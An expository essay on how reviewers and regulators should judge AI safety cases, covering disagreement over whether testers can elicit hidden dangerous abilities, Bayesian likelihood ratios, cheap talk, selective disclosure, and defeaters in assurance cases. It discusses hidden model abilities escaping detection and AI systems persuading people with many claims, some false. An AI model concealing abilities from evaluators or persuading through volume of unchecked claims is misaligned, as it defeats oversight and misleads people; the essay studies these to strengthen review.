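Two reviewers, Lind and Okafor, read the case. Lind puts the probability that the conclusion is true at 95%, and Okafor puts it at 40%. They go through the premises and disagree only about number 8. Okafor once worked on a model where a good team spent six weeks trying to elicit a dangerous ability and failed, but an amateur succeeded in the third month. She thinks this model is probably similar.

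The conclusion follows from the ten premises, so Okafor's doubts about them must add up to at least 60 percentage points. If she is 99% sure of each premise other than premise 8, those nine account for only nine points. That leaves at least 51 for premise 8, so she can give it at most a 49% chance of being true. Neither reviewer now needs to spend time on the list of abilities or the online service.

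They can also say what would change their minds. The company could train one of the dangerous abilities into each of twenty models, hide it, and give the models to the outside team mixed in with ordinary ones. If the team misses the ability in eight of the twenty, premise 8 is false as it stands, and Lind has to withdraw it or weaken it to "most models". If the team finds all twenty, Okafor should be less doubtful. She may still say that a planted ability is easier to find than one that arose by itself. That would be a new, smaller disagreement, and it might suggest another experiment.

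An argument might also suggest that the two sides have much more to disagree about. Aikin and Talisse, in *Deep Disagreements*, compare some disputes to the tip of an iceberg, with deeper disagreements underneath. Two people discussing the quickest way home may discover that one of them doesn't want to hurry and rather enjoys a traffic jam. Okafor might eventually say that no test could satisfy her. Lind would then at least know that more testing was pointless, and the company would know that it had to find another kind of evidence or another reviewer.

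The premises also commit Lind to claims that can turn out false later. If a user gets a dangerous ability out of the model in month four, premise 8 fails even if nobody is harmed. Because premise 8 is about any model, Lind can't rely on it here and then reject it when a rival company presents the same results from the same tests and team. He could still reject the rival's model, but he would have to find a different fault in its case.

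Suppose the company had only said "Nobody will be able to use it to cause the catastrophe", and Lind had replied "I agree" and Okafor "I don't." An onlooker could compare their reputations, but could not tell that they agree about nearly everything, or that an amateur's success in month three divides them. Nobody would think of planting abilities in twenty models. If a year passed without a catastrophe, Lind would feel vindicated and Okafor would say they had been lucky. A near miss in month four might not change either opinion, since neither had said in advance that it would matter.

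Lind could always ask Okafor why she disagreed, and once Okafor gave her reasons, they would be having an argument anyway. The company's list of premises only saves them the work of writing their own, though that would be a lot of work in a real case with hundreds of pages.

Reviewers who agree on nine premises out of ten may still be far from agreeing on the conclusion. Davson-Galle (1992), in *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements*, agrees with Fogelin that some disagreements cannot be resolved rationally, but suggests that such a disagreement can concern a single proposition rather than a whole system of beliefs. If the reviewers had agreed on every fact and differed only about how much risk the public should bear, planting abilities in twenty models would have been useless. They would still have learned that they needed someone with the authority to set the limit rather than another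 team of testers.

### When an equally able reviewer disagrees

Lind might also wonder whether he should be so confident once he knows that Okafor, who is as able as he is and has read the same papers, disagrees. Philosophers call two such people epistemic peers. Bondy and Godden set out the possible answers: both should keep their opinions, both should suspend judgement, or only one should change their opinion.

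In a well-known 2007 example from David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out in their heads what everybody owes on a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. It seems obvious that each should become much less confident, and that neither can use their own answer to show that the other made the mistake, because that would take the disputed calculation for granted. Adam Elga defended a general rule of this kind in the same year, which he called the equal weight view. Lougheed (2018), in *The Epistemic Value of Deep Disagreements*, classes Elga and Christensen as conciliationists, who think that people should revise or suspend their opinions when a peer disagrees.

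If Lind and Okafor split the difference, they will both end up at 67.5%. Anyone who trusted them equally could have worked out that figure from their two verdicts without reading the safety case. The argument would have influenced the verdicts, but it would add nothing once they were known.

Thomas Kelly thinks this can't be right. In 2010 he argued for what he calls the total evidence view, on which the original evidence still counts alongside people's opinions about it. Suppose the papers, properly understood, make the conclusion only 40% likely, so Okafor judged them correctly and Lind made a mistake. If they split the difference, Okafor has to move as far as Lind does, and the papers themselves no longer matter. On Kelly's view, Lind should move further, because Okafor's verdict and the papers both count against him. Kelly accepts that if enough people independently reached the same verdict,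 their agreement could outweigh everything else.

Lind doesn't know that the mistake was his, so Kelly's advice may look to him like permission to stay at 95%. Kelly can reply that people who reason badly often fail to notice it, and that this doesn't make their reasons any better. Still, the rule won't help Lind much at the time, because he can't tell whether he is following it.

Written premises help him with that, whichever view is correct. Lind and Okafor may be equally good reviewers overall but not equally good judges of premise 8. If Okafor has spent years trying to draw hidden abilities out of models and Lind is a statistician, he has good reason to defer to her about premise 8, and she may have good reason to defer to him about premise 9. He can conclude this without first assuming that either of them is right about the model. Elga thought that people on opposite sides of a tangled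 question like abortion seldom count each other as peers, because they disagree about so many related matters. Lind and Okafor agree on nine premises, so they don't have that reason to ignore each other.

Lougheed discusses another reason not to split the difference too quickly, which is that disagreement can help an inquiry. If Lind and Okafor both settle on 67.5%, neither has much reason to press for the experiment with the twenty models. They could instead report 67.5% to the decision-maker and keep arguing with each other, though the decision-maker might prefer both original figures and the reason for the gap.

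### Experiments on groups

Psychologists have studied what people do with each other's arguments, mostly with puzzles. In Peter Wason's selection task, you see four cards showing, for example, E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. You have to choose the cards you must turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose E alone, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while no letter behind the 4 could break it.

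David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the task to students in 1998, some working alone and others discussing it in small groups. Trouche, Sander and Mercier report in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014) that between 70% and 80% of those in groups solved it, compared with the 10% to 20% who usually solve it alone. The groups may have done better because people recognise a good argument when they hear one, or because the person with the right answer sounds more confident and the others give in.

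Trouche and his colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They first gave 42 students in Paris three short puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, though most people want to say ten. After each answer, the student read one printed argument written by an earlier participant, with nothing to show how confident that person had been. Students with a wrong answer read an argument for the right one on 40 occasions and switched to it on 18. Students with the right answer read an argument for a wrong one on 35 occasions and never switched.

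The second experiment gave a larger online group a single puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say that we can't tell, because we don't know whether Linda is married. Of the 166 people who gave this wrong answer, 65 changed their minds after reading one argument for the right one, and 62 of those could then explain it correctly. The people most confident in the wrong answer were no less likely to change their minds than the others.

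This experiment did not include people who were simply told another participant's answer, so it doesn't directly compare an argument with a bare claim, but one follow-up test comes fairly close. The researchers changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another *married* person, which made "cannot be determined" the right answer, and showed people the same arguments as before. The argument that had persuaded so many people was no longer sound, and only one person in 26 gave up the right answer after reading it. The wording and the fact that someone else had answered "yes" evidently didn't persuade people by themselves.

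In the third experiment, 98 Swiss students tried the Linda puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. Excluding a few groups that the researchers could not classify, 22% got it right alone and 63% after discussion. Eleven groups had at least one member who had been right from the start, and all eleven adopted the right answer, even though in four of them a member with a wrong answer had been at least as confident as anyone else. In five of these groups, one student convinced all the others, who all had the same wrong answer.

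In one of the excluded groups, a member had found the standard answer, but the group decided that "married" and "not married" don't cover everyone, since there are widowers and people in civil unions. They had understood the reasoning and rejected a premise. The researchers thought this was defensible, so they excluded the group rather than counting it as a failure.

Arguments did not always outweigh confidence. In the fourth experiment, 151 French schoolchildren aged about ten worked on three arithmetic problems. On two of the problems, groups that contained a child with the right answer nearly always adopted it. On the third, about buying and selling a stamp, only 8 of 13 such groups did, and the most confident child often won. Trouche and his colleagues also describe an earlier study of adults who worked in pairs on easy maths problems. The pair gave the right answer in all 24 cases where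 the more confident partner was right, but 7 of 12 pairs followed the more confident partner when that partner was wrong.

In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* (Maciejovsky and Budescu, 2007), people who tackled Wason's task through competitive auctions learned as much as people in ordinary groups. This suggests that shared information and feedback about payoffs can do some of what discussion does. In *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso), 239 Argentinian students judged whether arguments were valid. Groups did better than individuals overall, but not significantly better at judging the invalid arguments, so a committee may be no better than a single reviewer at spotting a flaw in a safety case.

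All the clear successes involve problems whose answer somebody can demonstrate. Patrick Laughlin called these intellective tasks and contrasted them with judgemental ones, such as estimating a quantity or deciding what is fair. In 1986 he and Alan Ellis listed four conditions for demonstrating an answer. The group must agree on a system of concepts, such as arithmetic, and must have enough information. Members who are wrong must know enough to recognise the right answer, and the member who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. The first condition is close to Fogelin's shared background, so experiments on intellective tasks leave out deep disagreements. On judgemental tasks, researchers find that groups tend to give more weight to the more confident opinions.

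Parts of a safety case do meet Laughlin's conditions. A reviewer who finds an arithmetical error in a failure rate, or a log with 300 attempts where the company claimed 400, can show it to everyone else. Okafor can't do that with premise 8 because neither she nor Lind has enough information, so the experiments give little reason to expect that the better argument would win if they discussed it. Their dispute is closer to the probability problems that Keith Stanovich and Richard West gave students in 1999. Specialists had long disagreed about the right answers to those problems, and the students found the arguments for the standard answers no more convincing than the arguments against them.

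## How much more should an argument move us than the speaker's word?

When nobody can demonstrate the right answer, a reader still has to decide how much to believe the company. One way is to treat what the company says as evidence. If companies with safe systems say "It is safe" more often than companies with unsafe ones, then hearing it is some evidence of safety. Receiving a safety case is also some evidence of safety if companies with safe systems provide one more often.

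The likelihood ratio measures how strong a piece of evidence is. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 should not change our confidence in the claim, because we were just as likely to see it either way.

Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, used this approach to explain why some supposed fallacies are better arguments than others. They had already pointed out in *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies* (2006) that the textbook fallacies have the same structure as arguments most people accept, so the fault must be in the content. One such fallacy is the argument from ignorance, such as "Nobody has found a way to misuse this model, so there isn't one." If one intern looked for an afternoon, this argument is weak, because we would expect nothing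 to turn up whether or not a way exists, and the ratio is close to 1. The same argument is much stronger if forty skilled attackers looked for six weeks, because they would probably have found a way if one existed.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that before hearing anything from a system's developer, a regulator thinks there is a 0.70 probability that the system is safe. Of 1,000 such systems, 700 would be safe and 300 would not.

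Nearly every developer will say that its system is safe. If 99% of developers with safe systems say so, and 95% of those with unsafe systems do too, then a regulator reviewing 700 safe systems and 300 unsafe ones will hear the claim about 693 safe systems and 285 unsafe ones. The probability that a system claimed to be safe is in fact safe is therefore 693/978, or about 0.71.

The same calculation works for a polished safety case that nobody outside the company has reviewed and for one given to reviewers whose job is to break it.

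| What the regulator learns | Probability if safe | Probability if unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Safe systems | Unsafe systems | New probability of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer says "It is safe" | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 693 | 285 | 0.71 |
| The developer has a polished case | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 665 | 255 | 0.72 |
| The case passed hostile review | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 560 | 60 | 0.90 |
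| The case failed hostile review | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 140 | 240 | 0.37 |

The polished case might have taken a year to write, but it raises the regulator's confidence by only one point more than the bare claim does, because a developer with an unsafe system could have produced one nearly as easily. The increase depends on how hard it would have been to make the case for an unsafe system, which the second number in each pair represents.

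Raising the share of safe systems that pass hostile review helps much less than lowering the share of unsafe systems that pass. If every safe system passed, instead of 80% of them, a pass would bring the regulator's confidence that a system is safe to 0.92. If only 5% of unsafe systems passed, instead of 20%, a pass would bring it to 0.97.

Suppose instead that a very strict review passes only 30% of safe systems and 1% of unsafe ones. A pass then raises the regulator's probability that the system is safe to 0.99, but a failure lowers it only to 0.62, not much below its starting value, because most safe systems fail too.

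Lind and Okafor, the two reviewers who disagreed about one premise in ten, could use the same ratio even though they start with different probabilities. If they both think hostile review has a ratio of 4, a pass takes Lind from 95% to 99% and Okafor from 40% to 73%, which narrows the gap between them from 55 points to 26. Their disagreement over premise 8 was about the second number in the ratio, the chance that an unsafe model would pass. Under premise 8, any model with a dangerous ability would have revealed it, so that chance would be zero.

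Researchers could estimate the second number by planting a serious error in each of twenty safety cases and counting how many the reviewers miss. If the reviewers miss four, the best estimate is 20%. But with twenty cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%, so the likelihood ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 14. Real errors may also be harder to find than planted ones, as with the planted abilities.

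### Talk that costs nothing

The regulator has little use for the developer's word, even if most developers are honest. Economists explain this with the theory of cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and that nobody can check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who advises a receiver, whose decision affects them both. The sender gives only a rough indication of the truth, which can be more precise the more closely their interests agree.

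In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) sets out a simple mathematical version that can be applied to AI. Suppose the right extent of release for a model is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 (none) and 1 (unrestricted), and only the company knows the right figure. The regulator wants to allow exactly that much, but the company always wants 0.1 more. If the regulator believed whatever figure the company reported, the company would add 0.1. If the regulator then subtracted 0.1, the company would add more.

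Precise figures are therefore useless, but the company can still credibly say "low" if the right figure is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. The regulator responds with the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. A company whose right figure is exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so it gains nothing by lying. Companies with a lower right figure prefer 0.15, and those with a higher one prefer 0.65.

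No three-word vocabulary would work with a bias of 0.1, but one would if the company wanted only 0.05 more than the regulator. If the company wanted 0.25 more, it couldn't credibly say anything.

A company that wants permission regardless of the facts is in an even worse position. If a particular statement secured permission, every such company would make it, and it would stop conveying any information. Economists call this babbling, and its likelihood ratio is exactly 1. The bare claim in the worked example has a slightly higher ratio only because a few developers of unsafe systems are too scrupulous to lie, or too afraid of being sued. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places such cases between cheap talk, where people can lie freely, and evidence that nobody can fake.

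A company may be believable about which of its two models is safer even when it isn't believable about whether either is safe. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and the buyer will take at most one. If the seller earns the same from both, it has no reason to lie about which is better. Telling the buyer which is better raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, so both sides gain. But Wolitzky doubts that such results are robust, since they depend on the seller not minding which good it sells. A company that made more money from one of its models would recommend that one.

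### Evidence that a company can withhold but not fake

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied the opposite situation, where a seller can keep evidence secret but can't lie about it. In the model in Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, buyers expect anything a salesman withholds to be bad news about the product.

To see why, imagine ten companies whose systems have safety scores from 1 to 10, one company to each score. Each company can publish its score or say nothing. If they all said nothing, outsiders would assume an average of 5.5, so the companies with 6 or more would publish. The rest would average 3, so those with 4 and 5 would publish too. The remaining three would average 2, so the company with 3 would publish. Then the company with 2 would publish, and outsiders could infer that the one silent company has a score of 1.

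This works only if outsiders know that the company has a score to publish. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose test is sometimes inconclusive. The seller publishes good results and withholds bad ones, and buyers can't tell whether a silent seller has a bad result or none.

Suppose again that the system has a 0.70 probability of being safe. If the test always gives a correct result, a company that stays silent must have an unsafe system. If the test is inconclusive half the time, half the companies with safe systems also stay silent. Out of 1,000 systems, 350 safe ones and 300 unsafe ones are then met with silence, so the probability of safety after silence is 0.54. A company with an unsafe system gains a lot from this doubt, and a regulator can remove some of it by finding out beforehand which tests the company will run.

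The same problem affects the hostile review. Suppose a company sends its case to three separate teams and publishes only a passing review. An unsafe system has a 20% chance of passing each review, so it has a 49% chance of passing at least one. A safe system has a 99% chance. If the regulator knew about this practice, one published pass would raise its confidence that the system is safe to only 0.83. If it didn't know, its confidence would rise to 0.90, which is too high.

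Refusing review can be informative too. On the figures in the table, the regulator starts with a 0.70 probability that the system is safe. Review would raise this to about 0.80 on average if the system is safe and lower it to about 0.48 if it is unsafe, so a company has a reason to ask for review if its system is safe and to avoid it otherwise. Companies may also refuse for innocent reasons, such as cost or trade secrets, and the more common those are, the weaker the evidence a refusal provides.

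### Soundness as a property of the checking procedure

Computer scientists have studied how someone can safely learn from a speaker they don't trust at all. In the 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a "prover" tries to convince a "verifier" that a mathematical claim is true. The prover may have unlimited computing power and may cheat. The verifier has limited power but can ask questions that the prover can't predict.

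In a common illustration, a colour-blind man has two pens that look the same to him, and his friend says that one is red and the other green. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to her again and asks whether he swapped them. If the pens are different colours, she will always be right. If they are identical, she can only guess, with a 50% chance of being right each time and less than a one in a million chance of being right twenty times in a row.

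The man still can't see any difference between the pens, but he can rely on a test that his friend would almost certainly have failed if her claim were false. He doesn't need to trust her or understand colour.

An interactive proof is "sound" in this sense if false claims rarely pass, whatever the prover does. Soundness here is a property of the checking procedure, not of an argument's premises and logic. The soundness error is the highest chance that a false claim will pass. In the worked example, it corresponds to the second number in each pair, which is 0.95 for the bare claim, 0.85 for the polished case and 0.20 for hostile review. The first number corresponds to completeness, the chance that a true claim passes.

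The comparison is inexact because a computer scientist can prove a limit on any prover's chance of cheating successfully, while the 0.20 is only a guess about the companies reviewers might face. A company that had studied the reviewers' methods might do much better.

Repeated checking is also less reliable outside mathematics. If a case had to satisfy three hostile teams, and their mistakes were independent, an unsafe system would have only a 0.8% chance of getting past all of them. But the man with the pens tosses a new coin every time, while three teams may have read the same papers and learned the same techniques. If they all miss the same things, an unsafe system that gets past the first team will get past the others too, and the second number stays at 0.20. (Some researchers hope to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge as a checking procedure of this kind.)

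Even with a low soundness error, a claim can have a high probability of being false. If only one system in a hundred were safe, a pass with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise the probability of safety to only about 4%.

### When an argument replaces the speaker's authority

Interactive proofs let the verifier ignore who the prover is. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) that a good argument can do something similar. In his first scenario, Arthur hears a surprising claim about rocks from a famous geologist and thinks it 90% likely to be true. He then hears an equally surprising claim from a fourteen-year-old delinquent and thinks it 10% likely. This is reasonable because he has only their reputations to go on. In a second scenario, two people make surprising claims about physics. One gives a detailed explanation with references, and the other gives an unconvincing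 argument with several unsupported steps.

Yudkowsky thinks that when we know only that an expert believes something, we still want to hear the expert's reasons, but that once we have heard and understood all the reasons, it matters much less who gave them. The expert's belief is evidence because experts usually believe things for good reasons, so it adds little once we have the reasons themselves. Statisticians say that one piece of evidence "screens off" another when it makes the other irrelevant in this way.

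Yudkowsky accepts that this is never complete in practice. An expert is more likely than we are to know about contrary evidence that the argument leaves out, and may be a better judge of a difficult step.

A more serious limit applies when the speaker also supplies the evidence. Readers can check a geometry proof without trusting its author. But when a company writes that attackers failed 400 times out of 400, readers have only the company's word for it, so any argument that uses this result as a premise still depends on trusting the company.

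Hahn, Harris and Corner point out in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that traditional ways of evaluating arguments don't account for how reliable the source is, but the Bayesian approach can. Suppose that safe systems pass a certain test 90% of the time and unsafe ones 10%, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 9. If there is also a one in five chance that the company would report a pass whatever the result, the chance of a reported pass is 92% for a safe system and 28% for an unsafe one, and the ratio falls to about 3.3.

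Even with a perfect test, which every safe system passed and every unsafe one failed, an unsafe system would still have a 20% chance of a reported pass, so the ratio could never be higher than 5. In a case like this, the reader's trust in the company limits how strong the company's argument can be. The company could raise that limit by publishing the logs or letting someone else run the test, but not by improving the prose.

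### Readers who cannot tell good arguments from bad

Arthur also has to be able to judge an argument in order to use it. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a friend who complained that people lack the skill of believing arguments. The friend thought people should accept the conclusion of any valid argument. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later decided this was a terrible idea.

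When he was young, he read *Ages in Chaos* by Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a radically different history of the ancient world. It seemed obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, until the rebuttals to the rebuttals convinced him again. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who had equally impressive evidence for theories that contradicted each other. They couldn't all be right, so he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should believe the professors.

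Alexander calls this the correct Bayesian response. If false arguments sound as convincing to you as true ones, how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence either way. In the worked example's terms, the ratio of the two numbers is 1.

The ratio is 1 for Alexander reading about Bronze Age chronology, but it needn't be for an archaeologist reading the same book. If we think of each reader as a checking procedure, some readers have a much higher soundness error than others. So Alexander and Yudkowsky don't really contradict each other. Yudkowsky is thinking of a reader who can follow the whole argument, and for someone who can't, the experts' opinion is still the best evidence.

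Alexander doesn't recommend ignoring all arguments. He says he usually trusts his own reasoning, but not on notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He is also glad that some people never learn to distrust arguments. They are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but only they can discover that something everyone believes is wrong.

A member of the public with a 200-page safety case is probably in Alexander's position. Finding it convincing tells them little. They would learn more from hearing that a competent reviewer had tried to find a serious flaw in it and failed, which is a bare claim if the reviewer gives no reasons. This gives some support to the view that we should trust an argument mainly because it has been checked. But the reviewer needed an argument to check, and someone has to be able to judge whether the reviewer is competent. Deferring to experts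 is also much easier in ancient history, where there are established professors, than in a new field where the experts disagree.

### Arguments that persuade by their form

Alexander's worry would matter less if bad arguments rarely persuaded anyone. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports the best-known experiment on the subject. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier at the City University of New York and asked to go first. Some heard only "May I use the xerox machine?" Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". A third group heard "because I have to make copies", which isn't a real reason, since everyone who uses a photocopier has to make copies.

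When the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, 60% agreed without a reason, 94% with the real reason, and 93% with the empty one. When the experimenter had more pages, the figures were 24%, 42% and 24%. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond automatically to anything phrased as a reason when the favour is small, but think about the reason when the favour is bigger.

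As the statistician Andrew Gelman shows in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the study is weak evidence that any reason will do, though people often cite it as proof. If we combine the small and large favours, 37.5% agreed without a reason, 50% with the empty reason and 62.5% with the real one. The gap between the first two is 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 11, so it could easily be due to chance. The striking result for small favours comes from groups of only 15 or 16 people.

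Valerie Folkes tried the photocopier experiment again in the mid-1980s. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, she reports that people were less willing to help someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than someone who said "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reason. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, also failed to reproduce the original result. But Folkes used different wording, and Gelman looked for an exact replication and found none. Langer and her colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

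Even if we accept its result, the experiment tested whether people do favours, not whether they believe claims. The empty reason also made no difference when the favour was large, and permission to release a dangerous AI system is a very large favour. That fits the puzzle experiments by Trouche and his colleagues, in which an argument that no longer worked persuaded almost nobody.

The evidence that people can be persuaded by the sheer number of claims is much stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 7,000 people. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had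 helped choose the topics and could win up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI systems moved people by a further 4.6. Eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap.

The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People who had heard a higher share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. According to *Evaluating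 Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a large set of earlier experiments, from 2025, similarly found that factual richness persuaded people more than tailoring the message to them.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7p, and talking to an AI system raised it by about 21p. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had disappeared.

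The experiments did not compare arguments with bare claims, and the participants were paid survey takers who heard only one side. Expert reviewers with time to check each claim might do much better. Still, the results make it harder to trust the feeling of being persuaded by a long, detailed case, since false details seem to persuade people about as much as true ones.

AI systems could also change the figures in the worked example. A polished case had a ratio slightly above 1 because such a case was a little harder to write when the system was unsafe. If a company can get an AI system to write an equally polished case for any system, that difference disappears, and reading it leaves the regulator at 0.70. Hostile reviewers who run their own tests would be less affected, unless they relied on the AI system's account of itself.

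## What must a safety case contain to be more than a list of smaller claims?

An AI system could turn "It is safe" into twenty smaller claims within seconds. The list would look more like a safety case than the original sentence, but if each item rests only on the company's word, all twenty are still bare claims. The system being assessed might also be unsafe even if all twenty were true, since the list doesn't explain why they are enough to establish safety.

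Engineers faced this problem in simpler machines long before AI. A hospital infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's bloodstream at a set rate. Some pumps for painkillers such as morphine have a button that patients can press for an extra dose. Weinstock and Goodenough (2009) point out in *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices* that such a pump must not let patients overdose by pressing the button too often. From 2005 to 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps, and there were 87 recalls.

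Suppose a manufacturer claims that its pump will never give a patient more morphine in an hour than the doctor prescribed, and splits the claim into three:

> 1. Nurses will enter the prescribed hourly limit correctly.
> 2. The software will block any dose that would exceed the limit.
> 3. The mechanism will never deliver more fluid than the software specifies.

This helps a little, since a nurse can dispute the first claim and a programmer the second. But the manufacturer has given no evidence for any of them, and the list has a gap. If someone loads a bag of morphine at twice the usual strength, all three claims can be true while the patient gets double the dose. The manufacturer needs a fourth claim, that the bag contains the strength the pump expects, and a reason to think the four claims cover every way the patient could get too much.

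### Where the reasons go

Engineers often draw safety cases as diagrams. Tim Kelly and his colleagues at the University of York developed the most widely used system, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). In GSN, claims are "goals" and items of evidence are "solutions". A "strategy" describes how a goal follows from the goals below it.

The pump's top goal would be that no patient gets more than the prescribed dose. The strategy might be to consider every way a patient could get too much, and the four smaller claims would hang below it, each leading to test reports or other evidence. The manufacturer could also attach the context (a general ward with trained nurses), a justification for the strategy (pharmacists, nurses and engineers searched for a fifth way and found none) and any assumptions. Adelard, a British safety consultancy, explains that an assumption in GSN is a claim that the argument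 does not support. If the manufacturer assumes that the pharmacy labels its bags correctly, stating this in the safety case lets everyone see that it is an assumption.

GSN has elements for recording reasons but doesn't require authors to use them. Astah's *Model Elements in GSN* lists a direct link from one goal to another as permitted, so an author can leave out the strategy. Guidance from the SCSC, the club of safety engineers that maintains the standard, describes the justification as being for authors who "feel the need" to explain a step. The manufacturer could therefore draw its list as a GSN diagram without breaking any rules. In *Integrating Confidence and Assurance Arguments*, Jarzębowicz and Wardziński propose closing this gap by giving every strategy an element that states its rationale.

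The main rival notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence, is stricter in principle because it requires an "argument", here meaning a warrant, between each claim and its support. Authors still break the rule. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise a published template for an AI safety case in which a claim about cyberattacks rests on evidence with no argument between them. An author can also obey the rule with a box that contains only the words "argument by testing".

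Leaving out the reason for a claim can hide the danger the claim was supposed to address. Weinstock and Goodenough imagine a requirement that a pump sound an alarm between 10 and 15 minutes before its battery runs out. Tests could show that every pump does this, but not that a nurse would hear the alarm or that ten minutes is long enough for someone to come and plug the pump in. A reviewer who sees only the requirement and the test results has no reason to ask about either.

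### Putting a defeater to the pump

A stated reason can still be a bad one. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways new information can defeat a reason for believing something. Suppose a wall looks red, and you conclude that it is red. If the painter tells you the wall is white, you have a rebutting defeater, a reason to think your conclusion is false. If you learn instead that a red light is shining on the wall, you have an undercutting defeater. The wall may still be red, but its looking red is no longer a good reason to think so.

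Safety engineers usually add a third type, the undermining defeater, which casts doubt on the evidence itself. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) defines all three. Suppose the manufacturer supports its second claim with a test in which a machine pressed the pump's button 10,000 times and the pump never exceeded the limit. A hospital report that a patient got twice the limit would rebut the claim, whereas finding that the flow meter reads low would undermine the evidence.

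A nurse might raise an undercutting defeater by pointing out that the manufacturer ran every test on mains power. On a ward, patients walk about with the pump running on its battery. If the battery dies and someone plugs the pump in again, it may restart with its dose count at zero, and a patient who has already had the full hourly limit could be given it all again. The 10,000 test results may be accurate, but they give no reason to think this can't happen, and neither would another 10,000 on mains power.

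The engineers find that the nurse was right, because the pump keeps its count in memory that is erased when the power fails. They move the count to permanent memory and make the pump refuse all extra doses for an hour if it can't read the count. Then they cut the power 300 times at random moments, using both new and worn batteries, and the pump recovers its count every time.

With no failures in 300 attempts, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. So an engineer from outside the team also checks the code and confirms that the pump can't release a dose before it has read the count. Weinstock and Goodenough recommend a similar combination for the battery alarm, because tests and an analysis of the design make a stronger case than tests alone. The manufacturer can now add a claim about power failures to its case, along with the evidence and a note of the doubt that led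 to it. The manufacturer also has a new problem to consider, since a patient whose pump refuses all extra doses for an hour may be in severe pain.

A manufacturer could also fill its safety case with objections that are easy to answer, such as "What if nobody presses the button?" *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns against such "confidence-inflating" defeaters. It recommends recording the reasons for including or dismissing each defeater, along with the assumptions behind them, so that reviewers can check the reasoning. If the manufacturer had recorded that it dismissed the nurse's objection because "batteries rarely run out", a reviewer could have asked how often they do.

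### Confidence as the removal of doubt

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of the Software Engineering Institute, based a method on defeaters. *Eliminative Induction* starts from an old distinction between gaining confidence in a claim by collecting instances that agree with it and gaining confidence by ruling out the reasons it might be false. They chose the second way, which became known as eliminative argumentation. Goodenough (2015) summed up the idea in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* by defining confidence as "absence of doubt".

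On this view, the last 9,000 presses on mains power added very little, because they ruled out almost nothing that the first 1,000 had not. The first power cut mattered much more. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012), the same three researchers express confidence as the number of doubts eliminated out of the number identified. Three out of four does not mean a 75% chance that the claim is true, because the fourth doubt may be the only serious one. The count also leaves out doubts nobody thought of, so a team that doesn't look hard can easily get a perfect score.

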